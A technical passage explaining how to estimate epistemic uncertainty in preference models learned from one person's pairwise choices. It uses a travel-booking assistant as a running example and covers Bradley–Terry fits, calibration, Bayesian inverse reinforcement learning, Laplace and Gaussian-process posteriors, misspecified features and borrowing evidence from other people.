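# Estimating epistemic uncertainty in learned models of an individual's preferences

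## What a model of one person's choices can and cannot know

A preference model is a statistical model that learns from one person's past choices and predicts which of two options that person would choose. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) describes the common way to build one. The builder assumes that the person attaches a number to every option and tends to pick the option with the higher number, then infers those hidden numbers from the person's choices. Machine learning researchers call the function that assigns the numbers a reward function; economists call it a utility function. An AI agent (software that takes actions for a person, such as paying for things) can use a reward function to score any action, including kinds of action the person has never had to consider, but the score does not show how much evidence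 supports it. This has become a practical problem now that agents such as OpenAI's Dots make purchases for users who give them access to their accounts. OpenAI opened this service to its 20-dollar-a-month subscribers in December 2026, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026).

For example, an assistant that books travel for one person might have a record of past bookings. Each was a choice between two options that differed in price and travel time, such as a five-hour train for €80 and a three-hour flight for €140. The assistant's builders fit a reward function to this record, and the assistant uses the function to judge the next booking. The booking it proposes, called the candidate action, always has an alternative, even if that is booking nothing.

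### Choices reveal only differences in reward

The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability of choosing A over B depend on the gap between their rewards:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns a gap of zero into 50%, a gap of 1 into 73% and a gap of 3 into 95%. Suppose the traveller's record yields the reward function

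r = −0.02 × (price in euros) − 0.5 × (hours)

The train then has a reward of −1.6 − 2.5 = −4.1 and the flight −2.8 − 1.5 = −4.3. The gap is 0.2, so the model predicts a 55% chance that this person takes the train. The two weights also imply that this person would pay up to €25 to avoid an hour of travel.

Adding 10 to every reward raises the train's from −4.1 to 5.9 and the flight's to 5.7, but the gap is still 0.2 and the prediction still 55%. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, point out that choices determine Bradley–Terry scores only up to an added constant. A single reward therefore means nothing by itself, and the train's 5.9 doesn't indicate that the traveller would enjoy the trip.

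If every past choice was between trips, the builders could add 10 to the reward of every trip, leave the reward of staying at home unchanged, and fit the record equally well. An agent therefore cannot learn from such bookings, however many there are, whether the traveller would rather stay at home. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strongly people prefer one option to another, states more generally that comparisons are meaningful only between items or features connected by similar comparisons in the training data.

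Unlike adding to the rewards, multiplying them changes the predictions. Doubling both weights keeps the price of an hour at €25 but widens the gap to 0.4, which raises the train's chance to 60%. The size of the weights reflects how consistently the traveller chooses, while their ratio reflects what the traveller cares about. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates these when it infers from a user's pairwise choices how much weight the user puts on various qualities of a generated text. Its weights sum to one, and a separate "temperature" divides the gap. On this normalised scale, fixing the temperature at one would have confined every prediction to between 27% and 73%, however decisive the person.

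People may not choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. They may be unable to tell two close options apart, or may have conflicting aims, and Benavoli and Azzimonti give a separate model for each case. Pukdee and colleagues proved that when choices break the formula, a Bradley–Terry fit converges to the Bradley–Terry model that is closest on average over the recorded pairs. In a synthetic test with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were still off by an average of 6.6 percentage points when the choices broke the formula, compared with 2.8 points when they followed it. Even when choices follow the formula exactly, the fit is guaranteed to recover the true probabilities only for the kinds of pairs in the record.

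### Two ways to arrive at 50%

Suppose the traveller has chosen between that same €80 train and €140 flight forty times, taking each twenty times. A sensible model gives the train a 50% chance next time. If the record instead contains no relevant choices, a model with no reason to favour either option also gives the train a 50% chance.

The forty evenly split choices are a case of aleatoric uncertainty, variation in the person's choices that remains however much evidence there is. The empty record is a case of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of evidence and can shrink as more of the person's choices are observed. If every probability of the traveller taking the train, from 0 to 1, is equally plausible at the start, one new train booking moves the estimate from 50% to 51% after the forty choices, and from 50% to 67% with no earlier choices.

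*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for attaching uncertainty to reward models, gives the standard way to split the total. Write the choice as Y, with 1 for the train and 0 for the flight. Then

Var(Y) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

where Var(p), the spread in what p might be, is the epistemic part, and the average of p(1 − p), the noise that would remain if somebody told the model p, is the aleatoric part. The total is 0.25 for both records. With forty evenly split choices it divides into 0.006 epistemic and 0.244 aleatoric; with an empty record, into 0.083 and 0.167. (Doing the same for a whole reward function takes a posterior, the probability distribution over reward functions that results from taking the past choices into account.)

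The 0.167 may be misleading because it averages the noise over every value of p that is still possible. It would drop to almost zero if the traveller turned out to take the train every time. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) uses a different measure with more sharply defined extremes. Epistemic uncertainty is complete when two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, one wholly favouring the train and the other the flight, and no other hypothesis fits better. Aleatoric uncertainty is complete when every plausible hypothesis gives the train a probability of one half.

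Which uncertainty counts as irreducible also depends on the features a model records. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which looks random until somebody knows the coin's full physical state. Much of the randomness then turns out to have been missing knowledge. The same could be true of the traveller's even split if, for example, an employer paid only for the twenty flights. A model that recorded who pays would then predict nearly every choice, but a model with only price and time would treat the whole pattern as random, and another forty bookings would not correct it.

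An, Xuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vision*, a research agenda with no empirical tests, that the distinction should change how an assistant behaves. In their example, a home assistant adjusts the lights by itself when it has repeatedly seen what the user prefers in the same situation, but only suggests the change when the same predicted probability comes mostly from other people's habits. They add that some people have no fixed preference between two options, and that repeatedly asking such a person will not make the prediction steadier.

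### Support and three ways to leave it

Support is the range of options and comparisons that past choices cover well enough to inform a prediction. For example, the traveller's past options might have cost between €40 and €450, taken two to seven hours, and all been by day.

A candidate action may have a feature that no past option had. For example, an overnight train costs €90 and takes seven hours. The fitted function scores it −5.3, the same as an afternoon train with that price and duration, which implies a 27% chance that the traveller picks it over the €140 flight. But the traveller might sleep through most of the trip and save the price of a hotel, or might lie awake until morning, and the past bookings contain no evidence about which. Adding an "overnight" column to the model does not help, because every past option has a zero in that column and so any weight on it fits the past choices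 equally well.

Shen and colleagues prove a general version of this. Choices give direct information about the weights only along directions in which the compared options differed. Given the weights along those directions, the model's estimate along any other direction depends only on its prior, which is what its builders assumed before seeing any choices. Ten choices can cover at most ten directions, and may cover far fewer.

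The forty evenly split choices all traded €60 for two hours, so they show only that the traveller values €60 and two hours about equally, which puts an hour at €30. Weights of 0.01 per euro and 0.3 per hour fit these choices perfectly, but so do 0.02 and 0.6, or 0.05 and 1.5, because all three pairs predict a 50% chance of either option. For a train that saves €60 but takes four hours longer, the three pairs predict a 35%, 23% and 5% chance that the traveller will take it. Even with forty recorded choices, this prediction depends almost entirely on which of the three equally good fits the builders happened to keep.

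Pukdee and colleagues measure this kind of gap with a number they call connectivity. For two candidate reward functions, they divide how much the functions disagree about the pairs in the record by how much they disagree about the options of interest. Connectivity is the smallest value this ratio takes for any two candidates. A value near zero means that two functions can agree on the whole record and still disagree about the next case. For the forty identical choices, it is exactly zero. They also computed connectivity for real datasets of the kind used to train language models, none of which is a record of one person's choices, and tested four reward models on one general-purpose set of comparisons. The two models trained on safety-related comparisons ranked 74% and 75% of the pairs correctly. A model trained on a dataset with roughly five to eighteen times the connectivity of their training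 data ranked 78% correctly, even though it separated the options by smaller margins. Connectivity is more useful for identifying unreliable models than for confirming reliable ones, because in the synthetic experiments low values reliably went with poor accuracy but high values did not guarantee good accuracy.

A familiar feature can also take an extreme value. If the traveller is choosing between a 20-hour coach for €40 and a three-hour flight for €450, the function scores the options at −10.8 and −10.5, which gives a 43% chance that the traveller takes the coach. This near-tie depends on assuming that the twentieth hour of travel matters as much to the traveller as the fourth. The record shows how the traveller values time only between the second and seventh hours, and the builders assumed that the same linear relationship holds beyond that.

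A choice can also combine familiar values in a new way. Suppose the traveller's long trips were all cheap and the expensive ones all short, and on a holiday weekend the options are seven hours for €400 or three hours for €450. The model assigns the slow trip a 27% probability because it treats each hour of travel as equivalent to €25, whatever the fare. But someone who accepted slow trains to get low fares may not want one at €400. A richer model could include an extra weight for trips that are both long and expensive, but this traveller's record contains almost no information for estimating it. The simple model shows no uncertainty about this effect only because its builders assumed that price and time do not interact.

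The traveller's choices also depend on which options they were shown. Benavoli and Azzimonti note that in many applications a model has only the option a person selected from those on display, as when a shop logs a click. If the record contains no night trains, it could mean that the traveller dislikes them or that the booking site never listed them, and the data would be the same in either case.

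The traveller may not have paid equal attention even to the options on display. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of a choice as the reward difference, multiplied by how much attention the person paid, plus a default that pulls towards one option regardless of reward. Suppose the traveller books whatever the site lists at the top 80% of the time, which is a log-odds of about 1.4. With attention set to 1, the top option could be better by 1.4 with no default, equally good with a default of 1.4, or worse by 1 with a default of 2.4. The paper proves that for any rewards there are defaults that reproduce the observed choices, so a larger model, a prior or more bookings of the same kind cannot determine the rewards without some further restriction. This uncertainty fits badly into the epistemic and aleatoric scheme, because it is ignorance that could in principle be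 reduced, but not by more of the same evidence.

### Calibration, on average and for one action

A single choice cannot show whether a prediction of 70% was correct, so calibration is measured over many predictions. A model is well calibrated if the person makes the predicted choice about 70% of the time when the model gives it a probability of 70%, and likewise for other probabilities. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is computed by grouping predictions with similar stated probabilities, finding the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by each group's share of the predictions.

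Suppose the builders fit the model without 200 of the traveller's choices, and then record for each of those choices the probability the model gives to the option it rates higher.

| Average stated probability | Choices | Traveller took that option | Observed frequency | Gap | Gap × share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 80 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.025 | 0.0100 |
| 0.70 | 60 | 45 | 0.750 | 0.050 | 0.0150 |
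| 0.85 | 50 | 42 | 0.840 | 0.010 | 0.0025 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 9 | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.0025 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.03, which is good. The stated probabilities are off by three percentage points on average. Most of the methods that *RewardUQ* compared on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, had an ECE below 0.1.

A model can have a low ECE without having learned anything about the traveller. *RewardUQ* counts every comparison in both orders, A against B and B against A, because "A over B" at 70% and "B over A" at 30% are the same prediction. Under that rule, a model that predicts 50% for every comparison has an ECE of exactly zero. Counting both orders here would leave the ECE of 0.03 unchanged.

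The problem is worse for a single unusual action. In the bottom row, the traveller refused one option out of ten. If that option was the only overnight train among the 200 choices, the model would have been right about every ordinary trip in the row and wrong about the one unusual trip, but the table would be the same. Even if the overnight train had a group of its own, with a stated probability of 0.95 and a refusal, its gap of 0.95 would add less than 0.005 to the ECE, because the ECE weights each group by its share of the choices and this group would hold only one of the 200.

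A finer table would not solve this problem, because an observed frequency needs a group of comparable cases, and they must be recent if the traveller's tastes are changing. To check the model's 27% probability that the traveller would choose the overnight train over the flight, the builders would need a few dozen similar offers that the traveller had accepted or refused. If the record contained that many, the overnight train would no longer be an unusual action.

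## Bayesian posteriors over a person's reward function

Three pairs of weights (0.01 per euro and 0.3 per hour, 0.02 and 0.6, or 0.05 and 1.5) fit the traveller's forty evenly split bookings equally well. A Bayesian method keeps every such pair and gives each a probability. The builders multiply the prior probability of each candidate reward function by its likelihood, which is the probability that a person with that reward function would have made the recorded choices. They then rescale the products to add up to one, which gives the posterior.

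Suppose the three pairs are the only candidates and start out equally probable. They predict a 35%, 23% and 5% chance that the traveller chooses the train that saves €60 but takes four hours longer, which averages 21%. If the traveller does choose it, those three numbers are the likelihoods, and the posterior probabilities of the pairs become 56%, 37% and 7%. The predicted chance that the traveller chooses the next such train rises to 29%. This single booking helps distinguish the three pairs, which forty bookings of the old kind could not do.

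### Sampling reward functions

Weights can take any value, so builders cannot usually list the candidates. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), showed how to draw samples from the posterior instead. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from a sequence of actions, such as a player's moves through a dungeon. In their likelihood, the probability that an expert takes action a in state s is proportional to

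exp(α Q(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the total future reward, with later rewards discounted, if the expert takes a and then acts optimally. The number α expresses how reliably the expert picks good actions. With two actions this is the Bradley–Terry model applied to α times the gap in Q. For a single booking with no later consequences, Q is just the reward of the trip.

"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" argues for inferring a distribution over reward functions because behaviour usually has several possible explanations. In its four-state example, a high reward on any one of three states would explain the expert's behaviour. The paper suggests a uniform prior when nothing is known about the rewards beforehand, and a prior concentrated near zero when most states hardly matter. In simulated adventure games, a prior that linked the rewards of neighbouring states recovered the true rewards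 better than priors that treated each state separately.

Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk over a grid of reward functions. At each step it picks a neighbouring function at random. It moves there if the posterior is higher, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old one. Over a long run, the walk spends time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. The sampler uses only ratios of posteriors, so it doesn't need the normalising constant. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, for a uniform prior, the number of steps needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states.

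Each of those steps can be expensive, because checking a proposed reward function means working out the best behaviour under it. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this can take hours in a complex environment, and a sampler may have to repeat it thousands of times. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the calculation round. Their sampler, ValueWalk, proposes Q-values first and then obtains the rewards from

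R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the best Q in the next state)

where γ is the discount factor. This is far cheaper than going from rewards to Q-values. It also makes the slope of the posterior easy to compute, which lets the sampler take long steps towards other probable values instead of short random ones.

Variational inference fits a simple distribution, often a Gaussian, as closely as possible to the posterior, instead of sampling from it with a Markov chain. Chan and van der Schaar's variational method, AVRIL, learns a distribution over rewards but only a single estimate of the Q-values. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) fits a distribution over the Q-values too. It compares the methods on 100 random grids of 64 squares, with five demonstrations of five steps in each. A 90% interval should contain the true reward of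 a square about 90% of the time. The new method's intervals did so 90% of the time and ValueWalk's 89%, but AVRIL's did so only 52% of the time because its approximation left out much of the uncertainty in the correct posterior.

The 90% result comes from a test on simulated experts whose rewards followed a Gaussian distribution and who chose by the same formula that the methods assume. The test therefore measures how well each method approximates the posterior when the assumptions about behaviour are right. It gives no evidence about people who choose in some other way.

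### A formula for linear rewards

For one-off choices and a linear reward, builders can avoid sampling by using the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian that has the same peak and curvature there. Benavoli and Azzimonti credit Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani with introducing this approximation to a more flexible kind of preference model in 2005.

Let θ be the list of weights and let d be the difference in features between the two options in a past choice, so that the reward gap is θᵀd. Differentiating the logarithm of a choice's probability twice gives −w d dᵀ, where w = p(1 − p) is the slope of the logistic function at the predicted probability p. A Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ for each weight contributes −λI, where I is the identity matrix. Adding these up and reversing the sign gives the curvature:

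H = Σ w d dᵀ + λI

The approximate posterior then has its mean at the best-fitting weights and its covariance equal to H⁻¹. For a new comparison with feature difference d, the standard deviation of the reward gap is

√(dᵀ H⁻¹ d)

The slope w peaks at 0.25 when the model predicts 50% and falls to about 0.05 at 95%. A choice the model already predicted at 95% therefore reduces the uncertainty roughly one-fifth as much as a choice it predicted at 50%.

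Suppose the traveller made twenty choices between trips that differed only in price, by €50, and twenty between trips that differed only in time, by two hours. If we measure price in units of €50 and time in units of two hours, the earlier weights of −0.02 per euro and −0.5 per hour both become −1. We add a column for overnight travel, which is zero for all forty choices, and set λ = 1 and, for simplicity, w = 0.25 for every choice. Price and time then each have an entry of 20 × 0.25 + 1 = 6 in H, while the overnight entry stays at 1.

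| New comparison | Deviation before any choices | Deviation after forty choices |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of price | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Three units of price | 3.00 | 1.22 |
| Overnight against day, otherwise equal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Seven-hour afternoon train for €90 against three-hour flight for €140 | 2.24 | 0.91 |
| The same train, but overnight | 2.45 | 1.35 |

(Using the exact slope for a gap of 1, which is 0.20, would raise the first figure in the last column from 0.41 to 0.45.)

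The fitted weights give both trains the same 27% chance of being chosen over the flight, but the posterior is less certain about the overnight train. One standard deviation either side of the estimated gap in reward corresponds to a chance between 13% and 48% for the afternoon train, and between 9% and 59% for the overnight one. The uncertainty about price grows with the price difference, and the uncertainty about night travel is the same as it was before the traveller booked anything.

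A record can also leave gaps between familiar features. Suppose that all forty choices instead traded one unit of price against one of time, so that d = (1, −1) in each, and that the traveller split them evenly. Then

H = [[11, −10], [−10, 11]]

and another trade of the same kind has a deviation of 0.31, down from 1.41. But a comparison in which one trip costs €50 more and also takes two hours longer, d = (1, 1), still has a deviation of 1.41. The best-fitting weights are both zero, so the model gives the dearer, slower trip a 50% chance. The builders could prevent this absurd prediction with a prior under which cost and time always count against a trip. That knowledge would then come from the builders, since the bookings contain no evidence for it.

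### Uncertainty about a gap

An agent that compares two options needs the uncertainty of the gap between them. It cannot get this from a separate interval around each reward, because

Var(r(A) − r(B)) = Var(r(A)) + Var(r(B)) − 2 Cov(r(A), r(B))

and separate intervals leave out the last term. For example, two overnight trains both take seven hours, one for €100 and the other for €150. Under the posterior from the table, their rewards have standard deviations of 1.93 and 2.13. Treating the two as independent would give the gap a deviation of 2.87, which would suggest that the model can hardly tell which train the traveller would take. But the two trains share the unknown effect of night travel and the same journey time, so both cancel. The gap's actual deviation is 0.41, the same as for any €50 difference in price.

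Separate intervals also depend on an arbitrary zero point. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes a cautious agent that scores each of two actions by its worst reward under any sampled set of weights. If the agent's builders shift the features so that one action's features are all zero, that action's reward is zero under every set of weights, and the agent picks it unless the other action is better under all of them. Shifting the features so that the other action has the zeros can reverse the decision, although nothing about the person has changed. The paper's solution is to measure every reward against a common reference point. For an assistant that proposes a booking, the natural reference point is the alternative, such as booking nothing.

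### Ignorance pulls predictions towards 50%

To predict a choice, a Bayesian model averages the logistic function over the posterior for the gap. If the gap is known to be 2, the traveller has an 88% chance of picking the candidate. With the same mean, the chance is 87% if the standard deviation is 0.41 and 72% if it is 3.

The average predicted probability stays above 50% however large the standard deviation becomes. A Gaussian centred on 2 gives a positive gap of any size more probability than a negative gap of the same size. The logistic function converts those two gaps into probabilities that add up to one, such as 73% and 27%, so their weighted average is always above 50%. An agent that acts whenever the predicted probability exceeds 50% would therefore make the same decision at every level of uncertainty.

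Averaging also obscures why the probability is moderate. A known gap of 0.94 would give the same 72%, for a traveller who really does take such trips 72% of the time. When the gap is uncertain, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, the probability ranges from 27% to 99% within one standard deviation of the mean. The total variance of the choice is 0.203 in both cases. It is all aleatoric when the gap is known, but 0.106 of it is epistemic when the gap is uncertain. An agent can act on that difference only if the model outputs the epistemic variance, or the standard deviation of the gap, alongside the 72%.

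Ramachandran and Amir proved that the behaviour that is optimal for the posterior's mean reward has the smallest expected loss. An agent that only maximises expected reward can therefore discard the rest of the posterior. The posterior's width affects what the agent does only if its builders add a rule that uses it, such as a penalty for uncertain actions or an option to ask the person.

### Curved rewards and neural networks

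The Laplace formula for a linear reward can underestimate uncertainty, which the table does not show. It gives the holiday-weekend choice, seven hours for €400 or three hours for €450, the same deviation of 0.91 as the choice between the afternoon train and the €140 flight, because the differences in price and time are the same. If all the long trips in the record were cheap, 0.91 is too small for the holiday-weekend choice, because a linear reward rules out any interaction between price and time.

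A Gaussian process drops the assumption of a straight line. It is a prior over whole functions, under which the rewards of any finite set of options have a joint Gaussian distribution. A function called the kernel, k(a, b), sets the covariance between the rewards of options a and b, and typically shrinks as the options become less alike. The covariance between two reward gaps follows directly:

Cov(r(a) − r(b), r(c) − r(e)) = k(a, c) − k(a, e) − k(b, c) + k(b, e)

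Benavoli and Azzimonti trace this "preference kernel" to 2011 work by Neil Houlsby and colleagues. With such a kernel, a past choice informs a new one only if its options resemble those in the new choice. For the holiday weekend, all four terms would be close to zero for most past choices, so the gap would keep most of its prior uncertainty.

The model's builders still have to choose how to measure similarity between trips. If the overnight column adds little to the distance between trips, the model will make confident predictions about the night train based on day trains, but if the column adds a lot, uncertainty about the night train will stay at its prior level. There is no way to tell which setting is right from a record with no night trains.

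A Gaussian process also needs an approximation, because its posterior is no longer Gaussian after conditioning on choices. The Laplace approximation gives a symmetric distribution even when the true posterior is skewed, as it would be for a traveller who took the cheaper trip every time. According to Benavoli and Azzimonti, when the noise in people's choices is Gaussian rather than logistic, the exact posterior has a known skewed form that is efficient to sample from.

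Neural networks have too many weights for the full matrix H. A reward model with two layers of 64 units has more than 4,000 weights, so its covariance matrix would have over 16 million entries. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) keep a Gaussian posterior over only 200 directions in the space of weights. They train the network briefly on a small set of comparisons and take the directions from the path its weights followed. After each new answer, the extended Kalman filter, a method from signal processing, updates the mean and covariance using that answer alone, while the other methods they compared retrain on everything seen so far.

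Zhou and Biyik called this PreferenceEKF and tested it on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions per task and answers simulated from the Bradley–Terry model. Overall, it predicted held-out answers at least as well as four alternatives and ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks. It had the lowest ECE on the one task where they tested calibration. They designed it for the preferences of one person, which suits a personal assistant, but leave open whether it would work for reward models as large as today's language models.

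By construction, PreferenceEKF shows no uncertainty outside its 200 directions. This may matter most for a new kind of action. If the overnight column is zero throughout the initial training, the weights attached to it receive no training signal and stay at their initial values. Directions taken from the training path could then contain little or no variation in the effect of night travel, which would make the posterior for a night train too narrow. Random directions would avoid this gap, and in Zhou and Biyik's tests they matched or outperformed the trained ones once there were enough of them. A low ECE on held-out questions from the same pool would not reveal that the posterior for a night train was too narrow.

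### Treating a written reward as evidence

People also state preferences as rules. The traveller might tell the assistant to book the cheapest trip under eight hours, thinking only of day trips. Taken literally, the rule covers night trains too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that an agent should treat a written reward as evidence about what its author wants, given the situations the author had in mind. They assume that a designer with true weights θ writes a particular reward with probability proportional to

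exp(β θᵀφ)

where φ is the average total of each feature in the behaviour which that written reward produces in the training environment, and β expresses how good the designer is at the task. By this reasoning, two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour in training are equally good guesses at the true one, even if only one of them matches what the designer wrote.

They tested this in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off grass and lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The designer wrote a reward function that worked on those maps, but the test maps also included 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot's features had a column for lava that was zero throughout training, like the traveller's overnight column. The robot sampled reward functions from the posterior and planned a path using the worst sampled reward for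 each square. It entered lava less often than a robot that followed the written reward literally.

A harder version had no lava feature. Each square produced 50 numbers, drawn from a distribution that depended on its terrain, and the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. This reward gave lava squares arbitrary scores, some of which could be high. The cautious robot still avoided lava, because the numbers from lava were unlike any in training and the sampled reward functions gave them different scores. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, since the classifier could label a lava square as a target before any reward function was applied.

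The Lavaland experiment shows that a posterior can reveal a danger the designer never mentioned, provided the features contain some information about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the method would probably fail if none of the possible reward functions were close to the true one, and give the example of describing terrain only by its colour values.

They also note that a robot which avoids everything unfamiliar would avoid a giant pot of gold. The 2026 experiments with variational inference measured this drawback on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best behaviour under the true reward scores 100. Across the worst tenth of reward functions in the posterior, that best behaviour averaged −4. A cautious alternative averaged 62 on the same measure, but scored only 76 under the true reward. The best behaviour averaged so low because it passed through squares that no demonstration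 had visited, where the posterior allowed for large losses that did not exist.

### When the features omit what matters

Where the data has no coverage, the prior determines the uncertainty. The overnight standard deviation of 1.0 in the table came from the builders' choice of λ = 1. It would be 0.1 with λ = 100 and 10 with λ = 0.01, and observing more day trips would not change either figure. A prior learned from other people's choices is easier to defend, but it is still a guess about this traveller.

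A more serious problem arises when the person cares about something that the features leave out. Suppose that saving €50 adds 1 to a traveller's reward and leaving at dawn subtracts 2, but the model does not record departure times. If the cheaper trip in every past choice left at dawn, its true reward was 1 lower than the alternative's, and the traveller took it 27% of the time. The model can fit this rate exactly with a price weight that favours paying more. After 2,000 such choices, the standard deviation of that weight is only 0.05. For a cheaper train that leaves at noon, the model predicts a 27% chance that the traveller will take it, give or take one percentage point, when the true chance is 73%.

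More data makes this worse because the posterior only compares the candidates with one another. On average, each new choice shifts probability further towards the candidate that predicts better, even when every candidate is wrong. The Laplace formula has the same defect because every informative choice adds a positive term to H, which shrinks the deviation whether or not the model explains the choices well.

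*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) tries to detect when a person's reward function lies outside the robot's hypothesis space. The robot infers the reward weights together with β, a number in the likelihood that measures how consistently the person acts on a given set of weights. If the best value of β is low for every candidate set of weights, the robot can conclude that none of them explains what the person is doing. As β approaches zero, the candidates' predictions become the same, so the posterior over the weights stays close to the prior.

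Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to the right weights with high β. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, β was low and no set of weights was clearly more probable than the rest, because distance from the body was not one of the features. In a separate study, 12 people pushed the arm to correct its movements. Estimating β significantly reduced the harm from corrections the robot could not represent, and made no significant difference for those it could.

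The method failed when a known feature was correlated with the missing one. From a different starting position, some people's paths away from their bodies also led away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high β that these people wanted to protect the laptop. The traveller's dawn departures pose the same problem. The model would explain those choices perfectly with the wrong sign on price, so β would be high despite the error.

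More varied evidence can help reveal a missing feature. If only half of the cheaper trips had left at dawn, the traveller would have taken the cheaper trip 73% of the time at noon and 27% at dawn. A model without departure times would be fitted to an even split, and its estimate of β would be low. But an erratic traveller with no settled view about price would produce the same split. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people choose. They add that either problem gets harder to detect as reward functions become more flexible, because some function will then fit almost any small set of choices. This is a drawback of replacing a linear reward with a neural network.

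Recent work uses questions to resolve part of the ambiguity. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for features that vary widely across a person's demonstrations. A feature may vary because the person doesn't care about it, or only because they weren't attending to it. Standard methods treat the variation as evidence of a low weight, so they can become confident that the person is indifferent. Their robot compares each feature's variation with simulations in which the feature did or did not matter. It then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind. In simulation and with a real robot arm, this recovered people's rewards significantly better than random questions or further passive observation. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) extends the approach to choices between two options, using the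 detected gaps to correct the posterior and direct the person's attention.

Both methods need a list of candidate features drawn up in advance. If the list included departure time, an assistant could find out why the traveller kept refusing cheap trains. Otherwise, the traveller would have to mention departure time first.

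## Borrowing evidence from other people when one person has made few choices

Most people leave short records of their choices. Users in PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, have an average of only 5.7 conversations each (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, 2026). Records of household purchases rarely contain more than 20 observations per household in one product category (Rossi and Allenby, *Bayesian Statistics and Marketing*, 2003).

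A model with ten weights can't learn them all from so few choices, so builders often use other people's choices too. If a traveller has never taken a night train, the builders can replace the arbitrary prior variance of 1 they gave the weight for overnight travel with an estimate of how much that weight varies among the thousands of travellers who have. Some of the model's confidence about this traveller's preferences then comes from other people's choices.

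### Other people's tastes as a prior

Economists and marketing researchers have pooled evidence this way for decades, using hierarchical Bayesian choice models. Each person i has a list of weights θᵢ, and the weights vary across the population around a mean m with covariance V. The model learns all of these together:

P(all θᵢ, m, V | choices) ∝ P(m, V) × ∏ P(choices of i | θᵢ) P(θᵢ | m, V)

A sampler repeatedly draws each person's weights given that person's choices and the current m and V, then draws m and V given everyone's weights. If people's weights are close together, V gets smaller and the model pulls each person's estimate more strongly towards the mean. Rossi and Allenby call this adaptive shrinkage.

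Revelt and Train applied the same idea to households choosing an electricity supplier in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit* (2000). With m and V held fixed, one customer's distribution is proportional to the population distribution times the likelihood of that customer's own choices. Such records are also short. In *Exercise 3*, a teaching exercise by Train and Croissant (2026), 361 electricity customers each made at most twelve choices. The borrowing does not depend on a Bayesian fit. Huber and Train found in *On the Similarity of Classical and Bayesian Estimates of Individual Mean Partworths* (2000) that classical estimation gives virtually the same estimates for individual customers as Bayesian estimation.

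Allenby, Rossi and McCulloch (2005), in *Hierarchical Bayes Models*, worked through a larger case with 946 bank customers. Each customer made 13 to 17 choices between two credit cards that differed in only two respects, such as interest rate and annual fee, but the model had 14 weights per customer. A choice between cards that differed in interest rate and annual fee gave no direct evidence of how much the customer valued rebates or credit limits.

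The model filled these gaps partly from age, income and gender, but these explained little. Being fifty years older lowered the expected weight on a low fixed interest rate by 0.85, while the weights of customers with the same age, income and gender still had a standard deviation of about 2.8. The model also used correlations between tastes. Customers who cared a lot about a low annual fee tended to mind less if the bank was out of state. Given the study's covariances, knowing a customer's fee weight exactly would reduce the variance of the out-of-state weight from 13.5 to about 8.1.

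The study estimated the average weights precisely, but the posterior for one randomly selected customer was wide. Allenby and colleagues warn that predictions based only on the best estimate of such a customer's weights are overconfident, and recommend using every draw from the posterior.

More customers would not remove this uncertainty. If the weights of 1,000 travellers are known and have a variance of 1, the estimated average has a standard error of only 0.03, but the next traveller's weight still has a standard deviation of about 1. Some published intervals cover only the average. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) derives confidence intervals for a single reward function shared by raters who differ in how reliably they follow it. An agent acting for one person would also need to allow for how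 that person's tastes differ from the shared function.

### How much of the confidence is borrowed

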